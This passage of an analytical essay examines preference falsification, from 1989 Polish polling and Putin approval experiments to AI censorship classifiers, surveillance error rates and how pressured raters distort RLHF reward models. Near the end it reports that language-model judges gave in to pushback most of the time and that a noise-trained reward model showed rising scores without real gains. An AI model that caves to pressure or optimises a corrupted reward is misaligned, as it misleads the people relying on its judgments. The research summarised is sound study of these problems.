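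Some people may also have misled the opposition's pollsters. Ligarski's *Sondażowy zawrót głowy AD 1989* describes surveys that Bogdan Zdrojewski ran for Solidarity in Wrocław. About 14% of the people approached in early May reacted badly to Solidarity's interviewers and refused to take part. Zdrojewski counted half of them as government voters. He also warned that a fair number of those who declared support for Solidarity would have backed the other side just as readily if it had suited them. His polls still pointed to a Solidarity victory by about two to one, which local activists dismissed as too optimistic.

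Ligarski concludes that the shock on both sides after the election was probably more staged than genuine, because polls had pointed to the result since early May. The polls did indicate the winner, but the size of the victory and the fate of the national list were still unknown. Jaruzelski also described his hopes for the Senate in a closed meeting, where he had no public audience to pretend for.

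Poles were not united behind Solidarity, despite its landslide in 1989. Bjork, in *The People's Vote That Ended Communism*, points out that millions voted against Solidarity and millions more stayed at home. The seat totals hide this because majority rule turned a large lead in votes into nearly all the seats. Four years later, the communists' reformed successor won the parliamentary election. Bjork sees the 1989 result as temporary support for one opposition group, and as dependent on choices that voters, activists and officials made at the time.

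When CBOS (2009) asked people how they had voted in June 1989, 70% of the 488 who said they had taken part recalled choosing Solidarity and only 6% the government side, far below the 23–25% who had told OBOP they would vote for the government. Some of the gap may come from deaths, since the government's supporters were older, and 16% could not remember how they had voted. But the gap fits Kuran's claim that people adjust their accounts of the past to suit the winner.

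### When support depends on looking popular

In Kuran's model, people who learn that a government is weak stop pretending to support it. They might instead have supported it sincerely and changed their minds when they learned this. *Endogenous Popularity* (Buckley, Marquardt and colleagues, 2024) tested both possibilities in Russia in 2020 and 2021, when Vladimir Putin's approval was above 60%. That was high by most standards but low for him, so the researchers could truthfully present it as good or bad. Some respondents read that a strong and stable majority supported Putin. Others read that his support was only at this level, which was lower than in recent years. A control group read neither description.

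| Survey | Support in the control group | Change after the favourable message | Change after the unfavourable message |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2020, national | 63% | −2 points | −8 points |
| June 2021, national, online | 52% | +1 | −6 |
| September 2021, national | 67% | −2 | −7 |
| August 2021, regional, online | 56% | 0 | −11 |
| The same survey, list experiment | 56% | −5 | −12 |

The favourable message had no statistically significant effect in any survey. The unfavourable one lowered support in every survey, although the evidence from June 2021 was weaker.

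The last row shows whether the message changed people's opinions or only their willingness to state them. If it had only made Putin's hidden opponents feel safer, more of them would have admitted their views when asked directly, but support in the list experiment, where they could already answer safely, would not have changed. Instead, support fell by about as much in the list experiment as in the direct question. Earlier experiments with Fidel Castro's name showed that lists of politicians can undercount support, but that should not affect this comparison as long as the undercount is the same in every group.

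Buckley and colleagues conclude that the change was sincere. But their list estimate is imprecise even with more than 14,000 respondents, with a margin of error running from a fall of about 4 points to one of about 20. If the true fall were 4 points, most of the 11-point drop in the direct answers would have come from people who stopped pretending. Some sincere change is very likely, but some people may also have stopped pretending.

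It is also unclear why good news had no effect. The researchers suggest that most people may already have believed that Putin was popular, but in a December 2021 survey they cite, only about 42% of Russians thought that a majority supported him. They also say that people may pay more attention to bad news. The unfavourable message said that his rating had fallen, which may have suggested that he was governing badly and not just that others disliked him.

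If perceived popularity creates real support, a bandwagon can grow without many hidden opponents. Some people join because they can finally say what they think, but others have changed their minds. Even a survey that removed all fear could therefore record honest majority support that disappeared within weeks. This would give rulers another reason to stage displays of approval. After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, according to Good Authority, Russian state media regularly ran stories about Putin's rising ratings. But the experiments measured opinions moments after people read a few sentences, and nobody knows how long the effect lasted or whether it would make anyone protest.

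### Whether the soldiers obey

A ruler can know exactly what the public thinks and still misjudge the forces meant to control it. In Russia in February 1917, everyone knew that the soldiers had grievances, but both the government and its opponents expected them to protect the Tsar. His usual guard regiments were at the front, and he had replaced them in the capital with new recruits whose mood was closer to that of the crowds. Three days before the monarchy fell, the British ambassador reported "some disorders" but "nothing serious". The recruits' discipline broke down when they met the crowds. In Iran, Khomeini feared that the Shah's army of 700,000 would crush the movement, so he told his followers to win soldiers over instead of firing on them.

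Syria in 2024 is a more extreme case. President Bashar al-Assad had claimed 95% of the vote in 2021. On 27 November 2024, rebels led by the Islamist group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham began an offensive. They took Aleppo within days and Damascus on 8 December, as government troops abandoned their positions, and Assad fled to Russia. Opposition to Assad was well known after 13 years of civil war, but few people foresaw how little of the army would fight for him. Russia was occupied in Ukraine, and Assad's Lebanese ally Hezbollah had suffered heavy losses against Israel, so neither rescued him again.

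Soldiers who see the next unit leave have less reason to stay, so an army can also collapse in a cascade. But a soldier who deserts may have been disloyal for years or may have decided that morning that the war was lost. No one can say how much of the Syrian army's collapse came from hidden disloyalty without knowing what the troops thought in October 2024. Rebels also captured the cities by force, which makes Syria a poor test of a theory about peaceful crowds.

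Iran's government survived the uprising of January 2026, even though dissent was no longer hidden. Protests had begun on 28 December 2025. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) describes millions of people on the streets in all 31 provinces, the largest protests since 1979. The government stayed in power by shooting protesters and bringing in foreign Shia militias.

Nobody has established how many people the crackdown on Iran's January 2026 protests killed. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that the number may exceed 30,000, and The Jerusalem Post's *Iranians testify about regime murders of loved ones in Jan. massacres* cites estimates of 35,000 to 40,000. In July, Novak's *Six Months After Iran's January 2026 Protests, Questions Over the Death Toll* (2026), published on a site that campaigns against the government, still described the number as uncertain.

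*بعد ستة أشهر* (Ilves, 2026), an Arabic newsletter written six months after the killings, reports that security forces killed thousands of people within two days. It adds that the official story of martyred soldiers and foreign-backed terrorist cells had become doctrine that nobody in Iran could challenge, and that dozens of prisoners linked to the protests were under sentence of death. In August, *Five January protest detainees face execution in northeast Iran* (Heidarkhani, 2026) reported that five more people in and near Mashhad had been sentenced to death or were at risk of it.

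Visible mass dissent was therefore not enough to bring the government down. A government that kills on this scale can raise the danger of protesting faster than a growing crowd reduces it. The Shah had wavered over using force, perhaps because cancer treatment affected his judgment, but his successors did not waver. The killings also made later calm harder to interpret. Iranians who marched in January and stayed at home in June may have been just as opposed to the government, but they had learned that they could be killed for protesting.

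### The regimes that did not fall

People who study surprising revolutions usually start with governments that fell, which can make hidden dissent look more dangerous to governments than it is. Suppose 160 of 200 dictatorships have a lot of hidden dissent and 40 have little, and 5% of each group fall in a given decade. Eight governments fall in the first group and two in the second. Someone who studied only those ten would find a lot of hidden dissent in 80% of them and might well blame it, although it made no difference to the risk of falling.

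The same problem affects explanations based on rulers' mistakes. Jaruzelski's election looks like a good example of the mistakes that Treisman found behind most democratizations, but rulers who stay in power also make mistakes. Treisman also found that using too much force was a more common mistake than using too little. This doesn't show that restraint is usually safer, because his sample leaves out governments that kill thousands of protesters and survive, as Iran's did.

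A fair comparison would include equally repressive governments that faced a similar shock and survived. It would also need measurements of private opinion from before the shock, because any taken afterwards would be influenced by who won. Elections are useful because each one produces a result that researchers can compare with earlier polls, whether or not the result surprises anyone. But dictators mostly choose whether to hold a competitive election, and those who know they are unpopular may never call one.

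## AI used to monitor people who censor themselves

Governments and companies use AI to sort far more posts, messages and camera images than people could check. Law (2026), a democratic activist and former Hong Kong legislator, writes in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* that China had 1.05 billion internet users by 2023, and that platforms such as WeChat and Weibo adopted automated tools because human reviewers could no longer keep up. Law gives an example of how fast these tools can work. In September 2025, a live microphone picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and living to 150. A WeChat user sent a colleague a joke about it. The message showed on the user's computer but disappeared from his phone, and the colleague never received it.

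Blocking that joke suppressed dissent but did not measure how many people found the conversation ridiculous. Suppose 600 of 1,000 people oppose a government, but only 120 of them dare to criticise it, in one post each. A filter that catches 95% of critical posts removes 114 and leaves 6, so it is very effective at censorship. But anyone who used its records to count opponents would find 114 and miss 486.

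### How a classifier learns to flag dissent

A *classifier* is a program that sorts items into categories, such as "sensitive" and "harmless". It usually learns from examples that people have already sorted. *A Classification System Approach in Predicting Chinese Censorship* (2025) describes the usual steps for classifying posts on Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter. Software splits each post into words and turns the words into numbers. A statistical model then learns which numbers are associated with censored posts.

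In an invented example, reviewers have marked 500 of 10,000 posts as sensitive. The phrase "pension cut" appears in 40 of the sensitive posts (8%) and 95 of the harmless ones (1%), so the classifier treats it as a warning sign. The table shows how this pattern changes when people become afraid.

| What critics do | Sensitive posts with the phrase | Harmless posts with the phrase | What the classifier learns |
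|---|---|---|---|
| Speak freely | 40 of 500 | 95 of 9,500 | The phrase is 8 times as common in sensitive posts |
| Nine in ten of all critics go silent | 4 of 50 | 95 of 9,500 | The same, but from only 4 examples |
| Only the pension critics go silent | 0 of 460 | 95 of 9,500 | The phrase suggests a harmless post |
| The pension critics post praise instead | 0 of 460 | 135 of 9,540 | The phrase suggests a harmless post more strongly |

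If all critics are equally likely to go silent, the classifier has fewer examples to learn from, but they still represent critics as a whole. The problem is worse when some kinds of critics are more likely to go silent than others. In the model by Daymude and colleagues, uniform punishment silences moderates while the boldest dissidents keep speaking out. A classifier trained in such a country would learn how committed dissidents write. If a crisis then led ordinary people to complain about their pensions, the classifier's training data would contain no similar complaints.

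### Yang's test on Chinese censorship

*The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, a 2025 conference paper by the political scientist Eddie Yang, tests this idea with an AI experiment and censorship data from China. Yang argues that the more governments repress people, the less useful information people's posts contain, and the worse an AI system trained on those posts will be at censorship. The argument extends Wintrobe's dilemma from rulers to the software they use.

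*Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (Farrell, 2023) describes the method Yang used in an earlier draft. Yang scored 10 million Weibo posts with a political sensitivity model from a Chinese social media company that Farrell doesn't name. This let Yang approximate the tools that Chinese censors use.

Yang found that censorship became less accurate as repression increased, especially during political crises. Training on more of the same kind of data barely helped. Adding posts by Chinese-language Twitter users on similar subjects improved accuracy significantly, presumably because those users wrote things that people on Weibo held back. Neither the 2025 abstract nor Farrell's account gives accuracy figures or explains how Yang measured repression, so they show the direction of each effect but not its size.

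The abstract of the 2023 draft, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), attributes the larger fall in a crisis to people revealing their true preferences. But a crisis also brings new events, names and slogans, which would confuse a classifier even in a country where nobody was afraid. Comparing crises in more and less repressive places would help to separate the two explanations. Heavily censored subjects may also be harder to classify for reasons other than missing examples, such as vague rules. The improvement from Twitter data is better evidence for Yang's explanation, because it suggests that at least some of the errors came from gaps in the Weibo data.

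Foreign data can fill only part of the gap. Law points out that people in China often discuss politics in a different style from people on Western platforms, and that foreign workers may lack the cultural knowledge to label Chinese posts correctly. Law also cites simulations in which added data did not offset the bias in the original data. This is compatible with Yang's result, since an improvement can be significant but incomplete.

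Censored platforms can still contain a lot of information. In *The Political Economy of Social Media in China*, Qin, Stromberg and Wu studied 13.2 billion Weibo posts from 2009 to 2013 and found millions that discussed corruption allegations, protests and strikes. They concluded that social media were effective tools for surveillance. Their data are old, and people may say less now. Weibo users may also have felt safer accusing a local official than criticising the national leadership.

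Some governments may tolerate criticism for the information it provides. Researchers led by the political scientist Gary King suggested that online discussion could help China's leaders learn what would satisfy the public and track how local officials perform (*Harvard team probes Chinese censorship of social media*, Harvard Magazine, 2013). A government that wants this information has to leave some dissent alone, even when it could silence it.

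### Whether current language models change the result

A large language model has already learned from text about many governments and disputes, so it doesn't have to rely only on a censor's examples to learn what criticism looks like. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) warned that such models could help build accurate classifiers from only a few examples. This could make finding dissenters cheaper, and the resulting surveillance could lead more people to censor themselves.

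This weakens Yang's argument about scarce examples, but fits Yang's finding that data from freer platforms helps. A language model learns much about political criticism from text by people who felt able to write it. *Unlocking the Wisdom of Large Language Models* (2024) argues, without testing the claim, that a model trained only on censored text might fail to recognise the content it was meant to control.

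*Revealing Hidden Mechanisms of Cross-Country Content Moderation with Natural Language Processing* (2025) compares classifiers trained on censorship decisions with larger models, including GPT-4o, without that training. Both had to predict which posts had been censored in Germany, France, India, Turkey and Russia. The test doesn't cover China, and it uses only posts that people chose to write, so it can't show how a model would handle what they held back. Yang's dissertation, *Automating Autocracy*, includes experiments on commercial AI systems and open-source language models, and concludes that authoritarian politics both increase and limit AI's usefulness for repression.

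More recent evidence concerns languages in which models have less training data. A Chinese law in force since mid-2026 requires people to promote "ethnic unity", and authorities are likely to use AI to enforce it. *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law* (Lopez and Ottinger, 2026) reports that the models tested would still write hate speech when asked in Kazakh or Mongolian. Writing prohibited text is a different task from detecting it, so this is only indirect evidence that detection is weak. The Chinese state is building datasets in minority languages that may reduce the weakness, but the improvement has not yet reached commercial models.

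A more direct test would train or prompt the same current model separately on posts from before and after people became more afraid, then compare how well it recognised criticism in a crisis. If it did equally well with both sets, language models would have largely solved the problem that Yang describes for censors, but not the problem of measuring opinion, because they can't count criticism that people never wrote.

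### The calibration dilemma

Most such systems give each person or post a score, and someone has to choose the cutoff that triggers an alarm. A low cutoff flags many innocent people (*false positives*), while a high one misses real opponents (*false negatives*). Anastasopoulos and Lian call this tradeoff the autocrat's *calibration dilemma*.

The dilemma is most severe when real threats are rare. Suppose that 1 person in 10,000 is a threat, and that the system flags 99% of threats and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. In a population of a million, it would flag 99 of the 100 threats and 9,999 of the 999,900 innocent people, so only about 1 in 100 of the people it flags would be a threat.

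The overall accuracy rate hides this, because a system that never flagged anyone would be right about 99.99% of the population but useless to the police. The next table uses invented error rates to show how the numbers change as the cutoff rises.

| Share of threats flagged | Share of innocent people flagged | Threats flagged | Innocent people flagged | Threats missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 99 | 9,999 | 1 |
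| 80% | 0.1% | 80 | about 1,000 | 20 |
| 50% | 0.01% | 50 | about 100 | 50 |

Even at the highest cutoff, two-thirds of the people flagged are innocent, and half of the threats escape. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that "no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic". That is true for a given pair of error rates, but a better system would have lower ones. If the system wrongly flagged only 0.01% of innocent people and still caught 99% of threats, it would flag 99 threats and about 100 innocent people. The arithmetic shows how low the error rate has to be, but doesn't rule out a system that achieves it.

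A second check can help too. If reviewers examined the first system's 10,098 alerts and were also right 99% of the time, 98 threats and about 100 innocent people would remain flagged. This assumes that the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated to the system's, which is unlikely if both rely on the same records. Reviewers may also have too little time. ChinaFile's *II. Service-Level Censorship* describes second-line reviewers, who check the work of frontline reviewers on Chinese platforms, going through about 50,000 items. If that is one person's workload for a ten-hour day, they have less than a second for each item.

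AI does much better when police already have good reason to suspect a small group. If 100 of the 1,000 people on a list are organisers, a system with the same 99% accuracy flags 99 organisers and only 9 innocent people. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is good at identifying known individuals in controlled settings, filtering predictable content and sorting leads for human officers. Recognising someone whose photograph is on file is also easier than predicting which stranger will cause trouble.

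How much false alarms harm a government depends on how it responds to them. If it detains everyone flagged in the first example, almost 10,000 innocent people and their families will have a new grievance. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that people learn from such mistakes that obeying the rules won't keep them safe. But a person in that example has a 1% chance of being flagged if they obey and a 99% chance if they organise opposition. A system can therefore strongly deter opposition even if most of the people it flags are innocent.

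AI monitoring may deter people even if it does not work. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe a "panopticon bluff", in which people overestimate what AI can detect and censor themselves as a result. They expect the bluff to fail once people see the system make mistakes, and they cite research in which people became less willing to rely on algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. But people may still fear an algorithm they consider unreliable if the police act on its results.

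### When people know what the system measures

Even a well-calibrated system can get worse after it is introduced. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government relies on it for control. Anastasopoulos and Lian apply this to surveillance. When people learn which words, movements or contacts attract attention, some change their behaviour, and the signs the system was built to detect no longer mean what they did.

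The monitor might not notice that organisers have changed their behaviour, because most of its alerts were already false. Suppose a system monitors a million people, including 100 organisers, and flags 80 of the organisers and 1% of everyone else. It produces 10,079 alerts. If the organisers change their behaviour so that it catches only 20 of them, it still produces 10,019. The system now misses four-fifths of the organisers, but the number of alerts has fallen by less than 1%.

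Retraining the system on recent data helps only if someone can label the new behaviour correctly. Officers can add organisers they catch by other means, but those they never catch remain labelled as harmless. Retraining would then use the system's own errors to train it to ignore these people.

This kind of change differs from the self-censorship that Yang studied, because an organiser who changes habits may be as active as before. The new habits make a particular protest harder to stop, whereas self-censorship makes discontent harder to estimate.

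### When officials distort the data

Officials who hide bad news from a ruler also distort the data that an AI system learns from. Anastasopoulos and Lian add that officials may exaggerate threats when leaders demand vigilance, and that companies selling surveillance technology may overstate its reliability.

Suppose two districts each have 100 protests a year. Officials in the first district report 40 to appear competent, and officials in the second district report 160 to appear vigilant. A model trained on these reports would rate the second district as four times as dangerous as the first. Leaders might trust this rating more than the officials because it came from a computer, even though it is based on the officials' false numbers.

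During the Covid-19 pandemic, China's Health Code system assigned people a green, yellow or red status, which could decide whether they were allowed to travel or even leave home. In 2022, depositors in Henan province who could not withdraw their money from rural banks planned to protest. Local officials reportedly stopped them from travelling by turning their codes red. Using the system to suppress a protest made its data worse, because a red code no longer reliably indicated a risk of infection.

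Anastasopoulos and Lian treat the end of China's "zero-Covid" policy as an example of "threshold whiplash", in which a government tightens control, provokes a backlash and then abruptly loosens it. Nationwide protests broke out in November 2022, and on 7 December Beijing announced its most sweeping relaxation of pandemic restrictions so far. The authorities also detained or pressured some protesters. The episode is limited evidence about political surveillance, because the Health Code was meant to control infection and economic strain also contributed to the change of policy. The Henan case involved deliberate abuse, so a more accurate system would not have prevented it.

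Cameras and other sensors might let leaders see events without relying on local reports. This would reduce one kind of distortion, but only if local officials could not alter the data before it reached the capital, as those in Henan reportedly altered the codes.

### What automated control has achieved

Imperfect systems can still be useful to a government. Cao, Li and Yue (2025), in *AI-tocracy*, examined an automated censorship system that a leading Chinese internet company developed and sold. They found that its decisions differed notably from those of human censors, but concluded that its main strength is profiling users and categorising information on a large scale, which supports other methods of control.

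This result limits what we can conclude from Yang's. An AI system that selects posts and users for closer review can be useful to a government even though it often disagrees with human censors. Law describes this division of labour in China, where AI does the first scan and people judge the ambiguous cases. But a profile built from public behaviour may describe a user's caution better than their opinions.

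The strongest evidence that AI helps to suppress protest comes from another paper with the main title *AI-tocracy*, by Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023). It combines records of unrest across China with records of government purchases of facial-recognition technology. The data cover 9,267 incidents between 2014 and 2020 and nearly 3 million government contracts between 2013 and 2019, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China’s authoritarian regime stay in control*.

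Local police agencies bought more facial-recognition AI after unrest, mostly in the following three months. They also bought more high-resolution cameras, and later hired fewer police officers and moved towards more skilled desk jobs. These changes suggest that they used the technology rather than buying it only for show.

Places with more unrest buy more AI, so comparing unrest in places with more and less AI would be misleading. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which affects whether people protest but which the police don't control. Weather that usually encouraged unrest had a smaller effect in places where police had already acquired more AI. AI bought by other government bodies made no such difference, so the smaller effect was probably not just a result of places with more police AI being richer or more technologically advanced. MIT's *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges* quotes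 Beraja as calling the technology "effective in chilling unrest".

The study can't fully separate the effect of facial recognition from the effects of the cameras and staffing changes that came with it. Its data on unrest come from GDELT, a database built from news reports. If authorities in places with more police AI also became better at keeping protests out of the news, recorded unrest would fall by more than actual unrest. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that China owes its political stability mainly to AI.

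Protests have continued despite these tools. The Peace Research Institute Oslo's *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* lists protests in China over land seizures, unpaid wages, pollution and local corruption, and notes that the anti-lockdown movement grew over months under extensive censorship. This doesn't contradict Beraja and colleagues, because a technology can reduce protest without ending it, but it is evidence against the idea that digital surveillance has made large protests impossible.

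It is unclear whether AI has made control much cheaper. Law cites a Taiwanese estimate that China spent 1,331.7 billion yuan on domestic "stability maintenance" in 2019, more than its official military budget of 1,189.9 billion. Governments still need people to act on what the software finds. Jie (Jason) Lian argues in an October 2026 article, as summarised by the Journal of Democracy, that "seeing is not enforcing", because the people a ruler relies on can shirk, defect or disobey.

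### Data on behaviour instead of speech

People can keep their opinions to themselves more easily than they can stop travelling, shopping or meeting friends, so a government that collects data on such behaviour might depend less on what people are willing to say. David Yang, an economist who also worked on the facial-recognition study, argues in *China* (2024) that modern China has used technology and advanced bureaucracy to succeed in a "high-information environment", unlike older autocracies that relied on coercion and knew little. On this view, a repressive government can still be well informed. He adds that, as its growth slows, China might return to the older kind of autocracy and use technology for state control.

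The facial-recognition study shows that data on behaviour can help authorities limit protest. It doesn't test whether they learned how many people wanted to protest. Effective suppression can make that number harder to estimate. If cameras keep 900 of 1,000 potential protesters at home, the police face a much smaller crowd, but they can also infer less from it about how many people are angry.

Some data reveal problems without revealing anyone's opinion of the government. Falling sales in a town may mean that people are short of money, and crowded clinics may mean that many are ill. A government can act on these signs even if nobody dares to complain. But the sales figures of two equally poor towns would look the same even if their residents blamed different people for their poverty.

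A monitor could also train a model to predict hidden opposition from many such traces. This would require examples of people whose private preferences the monitor already knew. Arrest records mainly identify people who were bold enough to act, and ordinary surveys identify those who were willing to admit their views. A model trained on survey answers would therefore learn to predict who says they support the government. If 80% of opponents claim to be supporters, it would classify most opponents as loyal, however much data it had on where they went and what they bought.

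## AI models trained on feedback from people who are watched

Developers train chatbots such as ChatGPT with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Paid workers or users compare answers, and training makes the chatbot more likely to give the kind they chose. This works only if people choose what they prefer. If they think that someone who can punish them will see their choices, they may hide their preferences, as frightened citizens may do in a government survey.

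### How ratings become behaviour

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual stages of this training. Raters see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Developers then train a *reward model*, a program that learns to predict these choices and can score any answer. Finally, they adjust the chatbot so that its answers score well. The reward model's scores then stand in for the raters' judgment, including on questions that no rater saw.

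Most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which converts a difference in scores into a probability:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Two answers with equal scores each win half of their comparisons. Working backwards, if a share *p* of raters choose answer A, its learned advantage over B is

ln(p / (1 − p))

Suppose 100 raters compare two answers about a government's response to a flood. One answer criticises the government and the other flatters it, and 60 raters privately prefer the critical one. If everyone rates honestly, the critical answer's advantage is ln(0.6/0.4) = +0.41. But if the system logs each rating under the rater's name, and half of those 60 choose the flattering answer to be safe, only 30 raters choose the critical one and its advantage becomes ln(0.3/0.7) = −0.85. The falsification rate *f* is then 50%, and the earlier formula for reported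 approval gives the flattering answer 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 70% of the ratings.

Training can then exaggerate the result. Developers usually add a penalty, of strength β, that keeps the new chatbot similar to the old one. If training fully reaches its target, then

new odds of an answer = old odds × e^(advantage / β)

The table assumes that the chatbot originally gave the two answers equally often and that β is 0.1.

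| Raters who hide a preference for the critical answer (f) | Raters who choose it | Learned advantage | How often the trained chatbot gives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | +0.41 | 98% |
| 10% | 54% | +0.16 | 83% |
| 20% | 48% | −0.08 | 31% |
| 50% | 30% | −0.85 | 0.02% |

The advantage changes sign when *f* passes one-sixth (about 17%). Around that point, a small rise in fear turns a mostly critical chatbot into a mostly flattering one, although 60 of the 100 raters still prefer criticism. If 80 raters preferred it, more than 37.5% of them would have to hide their view to produce the same reversal. Falsification therefore does the most harm when opinion is closely divided. A stronger penalty would soften the effect. With β at 1, the chatbot would match the raters' stated preferences and give the critical answer 30% of the time in the last row.

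Hiring more raters doesn't correct the error. With *f* at 50%, the 95% confidence interval for the advantage is about −1.3 to −0.4 with 100 raters and −0.89 to −0.80 with 10,000. Both intervals exclude +0.41, the value from honest ratings, so a larger sample makes the developer more confident in a wrong estimate.

### Why the usual checks may miss it

Developers often judge a reward model by how well it predicts new human choices. If those choices come from the same frightened raters, falsification raises the model's score. In the example, a reward model that always picks the more popular answer matches the raters' choices 60% of the time when all raters are honest and 70% of the time when half of the critics hide their views. The raters also seem to agree more, which a developer could take as a sign of good data.

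Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested how much wrong ratings damage reward models. Wu trained reward models of two sizes on a public set of chatbot comparisons after randomly reversing some of the raters' choices. Reversing about 16% of the choices halved the average gap between the smaller model's scores for better and worse answers. Halving the larger model's gap took about 33%. Accuracy barely changed at these levels, and with 10% reversed, the smaller model's fell by only 0.9 points.

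Wu then used the smaller reward models to choose the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 questions. A reward model trained with half of the choices reversed, which makes them pure noise, did no better than picking at random. But the scores it gave the winning answers rose as it had more answers to choose from, so a developer watching those scores would have seen what looked like steady progress. Longer answers tended to get higher scores, so the scores were not random.

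These experiments probably understate the effect of fear. Random reversals affect both sides, so they weaken the majority's preference but can't overturn it unless they change more than half of the ratings. If 30% of all ratings in the flood example were reversed at random, 54% would still favour the critical answer, and its advantage would be +0.16. If instead 30% of the critics hid their view and everyone else was honest, only 42% would favour it, and its advantage would be −0.32.

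Wu also found that reversing the 30% of pairs where the two answers were closest in quality nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the 30% with the clearest difference left most of it intact. In Kuran's model, people lose less by misstating a weak preference than a strong one. If raters behave the same way, fear would mostly corrupt the close comparisons, where Wu found errors do the most damage.

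### Whether raters have preferences to hide

Some raters have no settled preference, so their ratings can mislead a developer even when the raters aren't hiding anything. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on decades of survey research showing that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion, or form one on the spot from whatever comes to mind. They looked for such answers in two sets of ratings of AI answers and prompts. When they excluded the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Purely random answers would mostly have cancelled out, so the inconsistent raters must have leaned in a particular direction.

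They propose checking raters by repeating questions, rewording them and changing their order. This should expose careless or undecided people, but a frightened rater who always gives the approved answer would pass every check. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap, since someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" is also consistent. Screening could also increase the share of raters who hide their views. If 200 of 1,000 raters are inconsistent and another 200 consistently hide their views, removing the inconsistent ones raises that share from 20% to 25%.

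Another of Wu's experiments suggests that many preferences are weak. Fifty people compared chatbot answers and then explained their choices. On a fifth of the trials, the explanation page secretly showed the answer they had rejected, labelled as the one they had chosen. Participants did not report 91% of the 200 swaps, and some defended the answer they had rejected. One person compared answers about why Lucifer is called the morning star and chose one that mentioned the planet Venus. After the swap, this person praised the other answer, which calls Lucifer itself a planet, as "specific and accurate".

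The experiment suggests that slight pressure might be enough to change many ratings. It doesn't show that people give false ratings, because the swap came after participants had made their choice. Nine participants reported none of their four swaps but described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards. They may have worked it out too late, or noticed at the time and not wanted to contradict the people paying them. Wu rules out a wish to please the researchers as the explanation for the overall result, but it could still explain a few of these cases.

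### Raters who lose pay for disagreeing

Companies monitor paid raters closely. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) lists the usual methods, which include slipping in questions with known answers, measuring how often raters agree and using AI to estimate the quality of their work. These methods catch carelessness on factual questions, but on questions of opinion they can also penalise people for holding a minority view.

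The penalties matter to people who depend on the work. *The Data-Production Dispositif* (Miceli and Posada, 2022) draws on interviews with 43 data workers at a company in Argentina and on three online platforms in Venezuela. The Venezuelans earned about 20 dollars a week on average, when the country's minimum wage was, by the paper's figure, about one dollar a month. A diabetic worker who had to pay for her own insulin said she could not risk losing the job. Platforms paid out only once a worker had earned a minimum of 5 to 12 dollars, so anyone banned before then lost the money.

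One set of instructions included the line "We value your individual opinion" and a warning that workers who gave low-quality responses would be banned and not paid. Miceli and Posada found that in practice an accurate answer meant the one the client considered correct. An engineer at a German company that buys labelled data said that "noise is what doesn't fit your guidelines". A worker named Gonzalo described labelling hate speech for a client that would not count a sentence like "kick the latinos out" as hateful, though a Latino reader might well. The client marked work it disagreed with as wrong.

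*The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers, uses the term *performative alignment* for workers guessing what the client wants instead of saying what they think. It also criticises the common practice of keeping only the majority's answer, which removes whatever dissent workers were still willing to express. In one study it cites, changing who sat on a simulated jury altered 14% of the decisions about whether a comment was toxic. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022) cites a finding that 94% of crowdworkers had had work rejected or gone unpaid for it, and adds that unclear instructions often caused the rejections. A worker who can't tell why a client rejected an answer has good reason to choose the safest answer next time.

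This is good evidence that raters feel pressure to conform, but it doesn't show how often they falsify their answers. Miceli and Posada recruited their Venezuelan interviewees partly through online groups where workers share advice, and most of the tasks they observed involved labelling images, posts or search results, not comparing chatbot answers. The pressure also came from the client, not from a government or employer that the answers might criticise.

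Raters can conform without misrepresenting their own views, as when a worker applies a client's definition of hate speech because the task asks for it. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes raters who extend the designers' own judgment from raters who supply independent evidence. Developers want obedience from the first group, but it spoils the data from the second. Developers' practices vary. Anthropic's researchers reported in 2022 that they mostly let workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not select workers for agreement, although they banned a few who did very poor work.

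Replacing paid workers with AI judges would remove the fear of losing pay, but AI judges also give in under pressure. Wu had language models choose between two answers and then pressed them to change their minds. The median of the 13 models gave in 91.4% of the time. Having people check the AI's labels may not solve this, because checkers tend to confirm any suggestion that looks plausible, according to Munir and colleagues.

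### People who know they are training AI

Experiments have shown more directly that people behave differently when they know an AI system will learn from them. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything, so someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero. They ran five experiments, each with roughly 200–300 participants, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. People who believed their choices would train an AI system to make offers behaved in ways that would teach it to be fair, whether or not they stood to benefit.

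*Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) describes an earlier version of the experiment. Each participant accepted or rejected 24 offers of $1 to $6 out of $10. The 110 people in the training group rejected offers of $3 or less more often than the 103 in the control group, but the two groups treated fairer offers alike. It made no clear difference whether an offer supposedly came from a person or from AI.

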